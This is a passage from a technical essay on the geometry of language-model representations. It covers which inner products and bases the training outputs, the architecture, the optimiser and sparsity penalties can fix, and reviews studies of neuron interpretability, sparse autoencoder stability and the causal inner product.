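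Let r be the final residual vector and s the list of final gains. Then f = diag(s) √d r/|r|, where diag(s) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Undoing the gains leaves a vector of length √d, so every context vector satisfies

fᵀSf = d, with S = diag(s)⁻².

(fᵀSf means f·(Sf).) This equation describes an ellipsoid centred on the origin. Its axes line up with the coordinates, and its widths are proportional to the gains.

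Now compare two such models, with gains s and s′, under three assumptions:

1. Each model passes its normalised vector straight to the softmax formula. All gains are nonzero, and there is no output bias.
2. The models give the same probabilities and meet the conditions of the identifiability theorem, so f′ = A⁻ᵀf for a single invertible A.
3. The context vectors are varied enough to determine the ellipsoid. Precisely, the only symmetric matrix K with fᵀKf = 0 for every context vector f is zero.

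The second model's vectors lie on its own ellipsoid, so f′ᵀS′f′ = d. Substituting f′ = A⁻ᵀf gives

fᵀ(A⁻¹S′A⁻ᵀ)f = d = fᵀSf.

The difference A⁻¹S′A⁻ᵀ − S is a symmetric matrix that gives zero for every context vector. By the third assumption it is zero, and therefore

S′ = ASAᵀ.

So A must map one model's ellipsoid to the other's, which means it has the form A = diag(s′)⁻¹ Q diag(s), where Q is a rotation or reflection.

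This fixes an inner product. For two differences of token vectors, u and v, define

⟨u,v⟩ = uᵀ diag(s)² v = uᵀS⁻¹v.

In the second model the differences are Au and Av, and their inner product is

(Au)ᵀ(ASAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀS⁻¹A⁻¹Av = uᵀS⁻¹v,

the same number. In practice this means multiplying each token vector by the gains, coordinate by coordinate, before taking an ordinary cosine.

We can check this in the toy model. Its context vector (2,1) fits the gains s = (2,1), since it lies on the ellipse f₁²/4 + f₂² = d = 2. Suppose two other contexts have the vectors (2,−1) and (0,√2), which lie on the same ellipse. These three points satisfy the third assumption. The matrix that brought the gender and language directions to 45 degrees takes them to (2,−1), (2,−3) and (0,√2). For any gains to produce these new vectors, all three would have to lie on an ellipse with axes along the coordinates,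 af₁² + bf₂² = 2. The third point requires b = 1 and the first then requires a = 1/4, but at the second point this gives 1 + 9 = 10. So a model that ends in RMS normalisation cannot have the transformed vectors, whatever its gains.

Ordinary cosines can still change, because two models may have different gains. If we change the toy model's gains to (1,1) and double the first coordinate of every token vector to compensate, the differences (1,1) and (1,−1) become (2,1) and (2,−1). Their ordinary cosine rises from 0 to 0.6, while their gain-weighted cosine stays at 0.6.

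Orthogonality under this inner product describes a property of the outputs. The vector on the ellipsoid that most favours the female word over the male one is proportional to diag(s)²u, and it leaves the odds of French against English even exactly when ⟨u,v⟩ = 0. This vector also gives the female word the largest log-odds over the male one that any vector on the ellipsoid could produce, equal to √d times the length of u under the same inner product. But the network may not compute this vector for any text.

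The inner product also gives a rule for turning a probe w into a steering vector, diag(s)²w, which transforms correctly between coordinate systems. This isn't necessarily the best steering vector, since other rules are just as consistent across coordinates, including one based on the covariance of the context vectors. The ellipsoid has the advantage that adding more texts doesn't change it once the contexts determine it.

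The third assumption requires at least d(d+1)/2 contexts, which is about 8.4 million for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. Enough text is available for this, but context vectors may vary very little in some directions, and the data would then determine the ellipsoid poorly there. If the model has an output bias, the contexts must also determine the ellipsoid's centre, because the bias would otherwise let us move the origin. The argument would need reworking for GPT-2, because its final layer normalisation puts the vectors on an ellipsoid with one fewer dimension and a shifted centre. The second assumption still requires exactly equal outputs, as in the original theorem.

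### Does a singled-out axis carry one concept?

The symmetry argument alone cannot establish that neurons carry concepts. An untrained network with random weights has the same neuron axes as a trained one, but its neurons represent nothing in particular. Conversely, a direction in the residual stream might carry exactly one concept even though the architecture treats it like any other direction. One can prove that the architecture singles out an axis by working out which transformations are allowed, but showing that the axis carries one concept requires evidence from trained models, because that depends on what training produced.

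Early evidence from image classifiers was mixed. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most activated a random direction in a hidden layer had as much in common as those that most activated a single neuron. In 2017, Bau and colleagues used network dissection, which compares neurons with a fixed list of human concepts. As they gradually rotated the coordinates of one layer of the classifier AlexNet, fewer coordinates matched a concept.

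Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation experiment to see whether the nonlinear function explains this result. In an ordinary ResNet-50, whose blocks end in ReLU, rotation again lowered the number of interpretable coordinates. Rotation did not lower the number when they trained the same network without that ReLU, and it raised the number in ConvNeXt, which also lacks it. This supports the idea that neurons match concepts better than other directions do because of the function applied to them. But the two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable coordinates in any basis, so rotation had fewer to remove.

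Separate training runs do not place concepts on the same axes, even after the axes are reordered. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small classifier to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start. When the connecting layer could apply any affine map, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale channels (sets of neurons that share weights), accuracy fell by less than 10 percent in all but one layer, but was still clearly lower than with the affine map. Reordering and rescaling therefore account for much of the difference between the two networks, but what one network represents with a single channel may take several in the other.

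An axis can be special without being interpretable. The clearest example is Inception v1, an image classifier from 2014. Its neurons use ReLU, which makes their axes special, but Anthropic (2023) cites one neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts on overlapping sets of neurons. This view led many researchers to study sparse autoencoders instead of individual neurons. These models are trained to rebuild a network's vectors from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary.

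Nick Cammarata, who took part in the original work on Inception v1, now rejects that explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata blames problems in the architecture's later layers and weak tools for examining neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 percent were, with the same model size and training data. The original architecture also singled out the neuron axes, so that can't explain the difference.

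### How neurons behave in current language models

Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons a language model needs for a simple grammatical task. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributes to this preference, kept the neurons with the largest contributions, and set all the others to their average activations. If the preference remains, the kept neurons form a faithful circuit. They also checked that setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages removes the preference.

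About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both checks. (A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice.) Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP block's output had to be about 100 times larger. This fits the symmetry argument, because the output goes into the residual stream, where the weights can absorb any rotation. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the axes, because it compares neurons with coordinates at a different point in the network, not with random mixtures of the same neurons.

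They also found neurons to be as sparse a basis as the entries of sparse autoencoders when they estimated contributions with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for one particular input. With integrated gradients, a common method, neurons did somewhat worse. Both methods multiply a neuron's activation, or its change, by a slope, so rescaling the neuron does not affect the estimate.

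A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for one task, but each of those neurons may have other functions in other sentences. Arora and colleagues also examined individual neurons, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they traced 257 neurons with a high contribution, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. A single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This is good causal evidence for that neuron's role, but the 23 neurons were a favourable selection.

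Cammarata attempts a broader count, using preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately, as "poles". This suits gated neurons, since swapping the signs leaves the set of poles unchanged. About 90 percent of poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

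As Cammarata acknowledges, the new 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. During training, another neuron went from detecting the letters "iy" to detecting "diy", and then also came to detect "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalization and counts it as one job. The figure alone also doesn't show that neurons are better than other directions. Showing that would require applying the same audit to random mixtures of neurons, as in the rotation experiments.

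Much of the disagreement is about which part of a neuron should represent the concept. A neuron's input weights act like a probe on the residual stream, while its output vector acts like a steering vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study published by Anthropic. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John", because the program is John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John the Evangelist.

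Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' output vectors with a tool they call the J-lens, and tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. This rate is per case, so it is consistent with a neuron firing on unrelated texts. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The architecture makes this comparison possible, because the same rotation has to apply to the whole residual stream, but it doesn't guarantee that layers read a vector in the same way. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact need not have its own axis even if most neurons are readable.

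The output vectors are also useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons can predict their activations. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge model given a neuron's description could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This comparison is easy because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations, token by token, with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent as much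 of the damage as the best possible replacement would. They conclude that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the rest, but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the model's expert blocks raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its MLP blocks, the "experts", on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So although larger models are sparser in relative terms, an explanation of a single prediction may have to cover many more neurons.

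These sparsity figures may depend on a choice of scale. Multiplying one of a gated neuron's input weight vectors by 10 and dividing its output vector by 10 makes its activation ten times as large without changing what the model computes. If the ranking uses raw activations, this can move the neuron from the discarded group to the kept one. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector removes this dependence, because the two factors cancel. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the residual stream then doesn't change which neurons rank highest.

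## Can training or a sparsity assumption settle what the outputs leave open?

Ordinary cosines are often informative, as they were for the emotion vectors in Claude, which is odd if the outputs don't determine the angles between vectors. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) call it surprising that ordinary geometry captures some meaning when the training objective doesn't determine that geometry.

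This is probably because training involves more than the objective. It starts from random weights, changes them in steps that depend on the coordinates, and often penalises large weights. Each of these could favour some choices of the matrix A over others.

### How a penalty on size determines a metric

In the recommender systems that Steck and colleagues studied, penalising the user vectors and item vectors separately determined them up to a rotation. The same is true of a language model's token and context vectors. The calculation for that case is short, but it does not appear in any of the works cited here.

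Let the columns of G be the token vectors and the columns of F the context vectors. Choosing the shift b so that the token vectors average to zero always makes them shortest overall, so assume they are already centred. Among all models with the same outputs, we look for the one whose vectors have the smallest total squared length. After a change of coordinates by A, that total is

tr(AGGᵀAᵀ) + tr(A⁻ᵀFFᵀA⁻¹) = tr(SGGᵀ) + tr(S⁻¹FFᵀ), with S = AᵀA.

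Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the equality holds because tr(XY) = tr(YX). The total depends on A only through S, and following A with a rotation doesn't change S. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives GGᵀ = S⁻¹FFᵀS⁻¹, or

SGGᵀS = FFᵀ.

If the token vectors and the context vectors each span the space, exactly one S of the form AᵀA solves this equation, and that S gives the minimum. Only rotations and reflections remain free, so all cosines are fixed. The inner product of two token differences u and v is uᵀSv. Penalising one kind of vector more heavily than the other multiplies S by a positive constant, which doesn't affect cosines.

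In the toy model, the centred token vectors are (±½, ±½), so GGᵀ is the identity and S is the square root of FFᵀ. Suppose the only contexts are (2,1) and (1,2). Then FFᵀ has rows (5,4) and (4,5), and S has rows (2,1) and (1,2). The gender and language directions each have squared length 2 and their inner product is 1, so the angle between them is 60 degrees. The total squared length falls from 12 to 8. If the second context is (1,−2) instead, S is a multiple of the identity and the angle is 90 degrees.

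The two cases used the same token vectors but different contexts. In the first case, the contexts that favour female words also favour French ones, and the penalty turns this correlation into an angle. So a size penalty determines a metric, but the metric depends on the texts and on how heavily each token and context counts in the sum.

Real training only partly matches this calculation. The usual penalty, weight decay, shrinks token vectors directly because they are weights. Context vectors are the output of a deep network, so weight decay affects them only through the weights that compute them. If the model ends in RMS normalisation, shrinking the earlier weights doesn't shorten the context vectors. The outputs then already restrict A to rotations and changes of gain, which leaves only the gains for the penalty to determine. Training also usually stops long before a weak penalty has had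 its full effect. Testing whether GGᵀ and FFᵀ are proportional, as they would be at the minimum, shows how close a trained model comes to it.

Gradient descent has a related effect even without a penalty. If each context has its own freely adjustable vector and the steps are very small, GGᵀ − FFᵀ stays constant during training, because the loss depends only on the products GᵀF. If the vectors start small and grow, GGᵀ and FFᵀ end up nearly equal.

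### Can gradient descent make concepts orthogonal?

Jiang and colleagues studied a model of this kind. Each token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and each context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. Every token and every type of context has its own adjustable vector.

Their argument for orthogonality has two parts, and only the second depends on the metric. The first concerns two concepts, such as language and gender, that are separated in the graph of dependencies, so that learning one tells you nothing about the other. If every combination of concepts is possible and the model has learned the relevant probabilities exactly, revealing the language leaves the log-odds for gender unchanged. The resulting change in the context vector therefore has dot product zero with the token difference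 for gender. This is true in all coordinates because the dot product pairs a displacement of the context vector with a difference of token vectors.

Jiang and colleagues can turn this into an angle between two token differences only if the context change for a concept points the same way as its token difference. As with probes and steering vectors, this alignment depends on the coordinates. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces it in a simplified problem with two contexts, each of which fixes the value of one concept. The proof replaces the softmax loss with an exponential one and assumes that the relevant vectors start out orthogonal and equally long.

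This happens because the probability of the excluded value should be zero, so a dot product has to keep growing. Gradient descent increases it by turning each vector towards the other, since that is the steepest route when we measure steps by ordinary length. Measuring steps this way brings the dot product into a problem whose outputs don't depend on it.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies, the average cosine between context and token directions for the same concept was at least 0.97. The directions of different concepts were nearly orthogonal, as predicted, but with enough dimensions this was also true of concepts that depended on each other. Orthogonality in this model is therefore poor evidence that two concepts are independent.

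Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 7B. Token differences for different concepts were almost orthogonal, and the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned best with related token concepts. The alignment was weaker than in the simulations. They note that real models may violate their assumptions, for instance if tokens don't determine the value of every concept.

### Distances along a curve

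Some features, such as colour or date, have many values, and the vectors for those values often form a curve. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask when distance along such a curve matches distance between the values. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance D between them, and assume that each value has its own unit vector, which varies continuously with the value. They also assume that the cosine between the vectors of nearby values is a smooth, decreasing function q of D².

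The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos. Because q(0) = 1, this is about −2q′(0)D² for nearby values, so a small step of size D in the feature moves the vector by about √(−2q′(0)) D. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem that the length of any path along the curve is √(−2q′(0)) times the length of the matching path in the feature.

The theorem assumes a link between cosine and meaning, so it can't explain why training produces one. A general invertible map would break the link. Suppose the days of the year are evenly spaced on a circle around the origin. If we stretch one coordinate tenfold and rescale each day's vector to length 1, the days stay in order, but a day in one season covers up to 100 times as much of the circle as a day in another.

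The trained vectors showed no such distortion for dates. In an OpenAI text-embedding model, distances along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distances in the calendar. The fit was weaker for colours. GPT-2's vectors for the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order, but the distances didn't match the gaps in years. They did match, with a correlation of 0.99, after Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), because GPT-2 came out in 2019.

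The result for dates is good evidence that the coordinates produced by training are far from arbitrary. The result for years is weaker evidence, because the logarithmic scale was chosen after the simpler one had failed. The text embeddings also required keeping only the first few principal components, a step that depends on the metric.

### Does the optimiser single out coordinates?

The transformer architecture with RMS normalisation treats all rotations of the residual stream alike, yet in trained transformers a few residual stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why. In a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer were outliers of this kind.

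Kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far from the rest, measures the effect without requiring a threshold. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector would look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3.

To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all rotations alike, but the outliers remained. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, which counts against rounding errors as the cause. When they trained a model that rotated its vectors on the way into and out of the residual stream, the outliers appeared in the coordinates that the layers computed in, but not in the stream's own coordinates.

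That left Adam, the usual optimiser, as the main suspected cause. Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradients. If we rotate the weights, train the model and rotate back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was the cause.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran the missing experiment on a 12-million-parameter model. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. They trained the SGD model for about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Matching the loss matters because a poorly trained model might have low kurtosis for other reasons.

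Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also scales steps by coordinate) and about 3 with SGD. They then built a version of Adam that works in randomly rotated coordinates. Training with it removed the outliers without making the model worse, so Adam's speed doesn't depend on them.

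Together these experiments are strong evidence that Adam singles out residual coordinates. Those coordinates can therefore be special in models trained with Adam, even though the functions the models compute do not single them out. This does not show that they carry concepts. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates are outliers whatever the input, and suspect that they correspond to no meaningful feature.

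Outliers also affect cosines, and rotating the vectors doesn't remove the effect. Suppose 1,277 coordinates have size 1 with random signs, and another three equal 20 in every vector. Two otherwise unrelated vectors then have a cosine of about 1,200/2,477, or 0.48. So an optimiser can make a cosine reproducible even when the cosine is a poor measure of how related two vectors are.

### What a sparsity penalty fixes

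Sparsity offers another way to choose a basis. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector h as Dz, usually plus a constant vector. The columns of D are the dictionary entries, or features, and the code z lists how strongly each is active. Without sparsity, we could replace D with DB and z with B⁻¹z for any invertible matrix B without changing the reconstruction.

Yao and colleagues point out that a penalty on each coordinate of the code reduces this freedom to signed permutations, which only reorder entries and flip signs. To prove this for the common L1 penalty, Σ|zᵢ|, let M be a matrix that leaves the penalty unchanged for every code. The absolute values in each column of M then add up to 1. Let any two columns have entries aᵢ and bᵢ. Applying M to the sum and difference of the two corresponding unit vectors shows that Σ|aᵢ + bᵢ| and Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ| are both 2. Since |aᵢ + bᵢ| +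 |aᵢ − bᵢ| is twice the larger of |aᵢ| and |bᵢ|, the larger values add up to 2. All the absolute values in both columns also add up to 2, so the smaller ones must be zero. No two columns therefore have nonzero entries in the same row, so each column has a single nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1.

The reconstruction loss depends on a metric on the activations, although the penalty on the codes does not. The loss is the squared length of h − Dz, and only rotations and reflections of h leave it unchanged for every possible error. If an autoencoder can represent only one of two features, training will favour the one that contributes more length, and stretching a coordinate can reverse which one that is. This matters less in a residual stream with RMS normalisation, where the architecture already fixes angles. For attention keys or values, the choice of metric needs separate justification.

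The proof also covers only exact mixing of a single dictionary. It doesn't rule out a quite different dictionary that performs equally well.

### When is the dictionary unique?

Suppose a dictionary contains (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,−1), and each code may use two entries. The vector (3,1) can be written as 3(1,0) + 1(0,1) or as 2(1,1) + 1(1,−1), and the data give no reason to prefer either code.

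The spark condition excludes such cases by requiring that two different codes with at most k active entries never give the same vector. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem showing that, under this condition, exact reconstruction of a sufficiently varied data set determines the dictionary and the codes up to order and scale. An invertible map can't make two different vectors equal, so the spark condition doesn't depend on the metric. However, for codes with K entries of which k are active, the theorem requires a data set whose size is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k entries from K. For K = 4,096 and k = 40, this size is a 195-digit number. A smaller data set might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

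Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a version that allows small errors. It says that two autoencoders trained on the same distribution have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if both meet these conditions:

1. The reconstruction error is at most ε on almost every input.
2. Take the entries active on either of two independent inputs. Any code z that uses only those entries must satisfy (1−δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1+δ)|z|² for a small δ, so the entries are close to orthogonal.
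3. Entries occur in varied combinations. For any two entries i and j, two inputs can share i alone, or one can use i and the other j with no overlap.
4. For each combination, the strengths vary freely over some region.

If everything else is held fixed, the differences between the two autoencoders vanish as ε goes to zero. This guarantee depends on a metric because the first two conditions, unlike the spark condition, involve lengths. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different entries, so a stable dictionary does not always determine which entries activate.

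Nelson and colleagues built autoencoders to fit the theory and tested them on synthetic data with known features. Two runs of the standard type, TopK, which keeps the k largest activations, had a dictionary similarity (average cosine between matched entries) of 0.61, and the overlap between the entries they activated was 0.11. The most elaborate new design raised these to 0.999 and 0.997. But on activations from the language model Pythia-160M, it scored 0.80 and 0.38, slightly below TopK's 0.81 and 0.40, although it reconstructed the activations better. They attribute this to optimisation. The reconstruction error also remained substantial, so the theorem guarantees little there.

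*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery of the true features under the stricter assumption of extreme sparsity, where an input almost never has more than one active feature, but text rarely meets this assumption.

### How many features recur with a new seed?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and the same data, in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired features across runs to maximise average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two runs on Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with 131,000 features, shared 30 percent. Even with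 nine seeds, about 35 percent of a run's features appeared in no other run. Many of these had good explanations, so a feature can be easy to interpret without being reproducible.

Song and colleagues are more hopeful, reporting a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. The two results are compatible because their figure is an average cosine, which can be high even if many features fall below a threshold of 0.7. The Pythia results of Nelson and colleagues show that large differences can remain despite a high average, since a similarity of 0.81 went with an overlap of only 0.40 between active entries.

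In the largest follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of features were stable and 10 percent unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 percent. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but reconstructed the activations less well.

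Removing unstable features raised the model's prediction loss much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

The unstable features of one run spanned roughly the same subspace as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run may arrive at a different basis for that shared subspace. In a synthetic test, 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Each of those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost always. This shows that the mechanism can make features unstable. The evidence that it explains GPT-2 is weaker, because the unstable features there had an effective dimension about 60 percent that of the whole space, and any two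 subspaces that large overlap a good deal.

A control experiment supports using stability as a test. When autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatically generated explanations could still score well.

### What would stability across runs show?

If a feature recurs when training is repeated with a new seed, that is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the random starting point. It may still depend on the metric, because every run used the same reconstruction loss, which itself depends on the metric. Principal components, for example, are the same on every run but change with the metric. Matching features across runs by cosine similarity also depends on the metric, but comparing which texts activate them does not.

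A feature's failure to recur is evidence against the claim that an autoencoder has found the model's one true set of features. The feature may still be useful, and a claim about the subspace it belongs to may still hold.

These autoencoder studies also kept the language model fixed, so they can't show whether training a new model would produce the same geometry. Researchers would have to retrain the language model with several seeds and measure the same angle each time. They could compare angles in the residual stream without aligning the models, because rotations don't change cosines.

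If the angle between the gender and language directions stayed the same across seeds, it would be a property of the training recipe. Changing the optimiser, weight decay and architecture would show whether the angle depends on them. An angle that stayed the same through all these changes could still come from the training texts. In the size-penalty example, the angle moved from 90 to 60 degrees because female and French words tended to be likely in the same contexts.

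## How is the causal inner product derived, and which steps are choices?

Park and colleagues start from what words mean, whereas the size penalty, the architecture and the optimiser can fix an angle without reference to meaning. They show that next-token training does not determine an inner product at the last layer. They then add their own principle, that concepts able to vary independently of each other should have orthogonal directions. They call an inner product with this property a causal inner product, and they derive a formula for one from the model's token vectors.

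### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues define a concept as a hidden variable through which the context influences the next word. They consider only concepts with two values and assume that the word reveals the value. Pairs of words that differ only in that value then specify the concept. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" specify gender.

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because they cannot vary independently.

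Each concept i can have one direction among the token vectors and another among the context vectors. The first, its readout direction uᵢ, is defined so that the difference between the token vectors in every word pair for the concept is a positive multiple of uᵢ. The log-odds between the two words are then a positive multiple of f(x)·uᵢ, so uᵢ works as a linear probe. Park and colleagues suggest viewing it as an ideal probe. If French text were mostly about men, a probe fitted to text could learn that correlation, but the word pairs would not contain it.

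The steering direction sᵢ comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two contexts must give the concept different probabilities but agree about every separable concept. If the differences between their context vectors are all positive multiples of one vector, that vector is sᵢ. Park and colleagues prove that

sᵢ·uᵢ > 0, and sᵢ·uⱼ = 0 for every concept j separable from i.

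This follows from the log-odds formula, because adding sᵢ to a context vector changes the log-odds for concept j by a multiple of sᵢ·uⱼ. Conversely, the two conditions determine sᵢ up to its length if d − 1 concepts are separable from i and their readout directions form a basis together with uᵢ.

Steering along sᵢ therefore changes the odds of "queen" against "king" but not the odds of "roi" against "king". This guarantee covers only the odds within a pair. In their later paper on the information geometry of softmax, Park and colleagues point out that the probabilities themselves can still shift, because the scores of other tokens change too.

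None of this needs a metric, because every dot product so far pairs a displacement of the context vector with a readout.

### The definition and the first theorem

An inner product on readout directions has the form ⟨u,v⟩ = u·(Mv), where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. It is causal if ⟨uᵢ,uⱼ⟩ = 0 whenever uᵢ and uⱼ represent separable concepts.

Under the basis condition above, any causal inner product turns readout directions into steering directions. The vector Muᵢ satisfies

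(Muᵢ)·uᵢ = ⟨uᵢ,uᵢ⟩ > 0, and (Muᵢ)·uⱼ = ⟨uᵢ,uⱼ⟩ = 0,

which are exactly the two conditions that determine sᵢ. So Muᵢ is the steering direction, up to a positive factor. The result is useful because word pairs are easy to collect, while pairs of prompts that change one concept and nothing else are not.

### From orthogonality to a covariance matrix

One could in principle solve for M by measuring the readout directions of many concepts, but Park and colleagues consider this infeasible because it takes too many concepts and each direction is hard to estimate. They instead assume that, for separable concepts i and j, sᵢ·g(y) and sⱼ·g(y) are independent when y is a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For example, learning that a random token is French tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof only requires the two quantities to be uncorrelated.

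Now suppose that d concepts are all separable from one another and that their readout directions form a basis. Scale each direction so that ⟨uᵢ,uᵢ⟩ = 1, and let the directions be the columns of a matrix G. (In the size-penalty calculation the columns of G were token vectors.) The columns have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal under the causal inner product, so

GᵀMG = I, which gives M = G⁻ᵀG⁻¹ and M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

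The steering directions are the columns of MG, which equals G⁻ᵀ. Let Cov(g) be the covariance matrix of the token vectors, counting every token equally. The covariances between the readings sᵢ·g(y) are the entries of G⁻¹Cov(g)G⁻ᵀ, and by assumption this matrix is diagonal. Call it D⁻¹. Then

Cov(g) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ, and therefore GᵀCov(g)⁻¹G = D.

The diagonal entries of D⁻¹ are variances. Each one measures how far steering along one concept spreads out the scores of the tokens.

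Park and colleagues say plainly that D is free and that they have no principle for choosing it. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, and making d directions mutually orthogonal imposes d(d−1)/2 conditions, which leaves d. For their experiments they set D = I. Then Cov(g) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and the inner product is

⟨u,v⟩ = u·(Cov(g)⁻¹v).

This is the ordinary dot product after whitening the token vectors, and nobody needs to know a single concept direction to compute it.

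Later papers tend to start from this formula and leave out D. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) still calls the causal inner product "a particular choice of inner product", but estimates it by whitening without discussing other values of D. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) defines the inner product by the covariance formula. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) treats the geometry as an adjustable setting and tries both whitening and the unchanged coordinates.

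### Two causal inner products for the same vectors

Suppose d = 2, the readout directions of two separable concepts lie along (1,0) and (0,1), and the covariance matrix of the token vectors is diag(4,1).

The dot product, M = I, is causal here. The two directions already have length 1, so G = I and D = diag(1/4,1). The inverse covariance, M = diag(1/4,1), is also causal. The direction (1,0) has length 1/2 under it, so we scale it to (2,0). Then G = diag(2,1), GGᵀ = diag(4,1) = M⁻¹, and D = I.

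Both give a cosine of 0 between the two concepts, but they disagree about other directions. The cosine between (1,0) and (1,1) is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 under the dot product. Under the inverse covariance it is

(1/4) / (√(1/4) · √(5/4)) ≈ 0.45.

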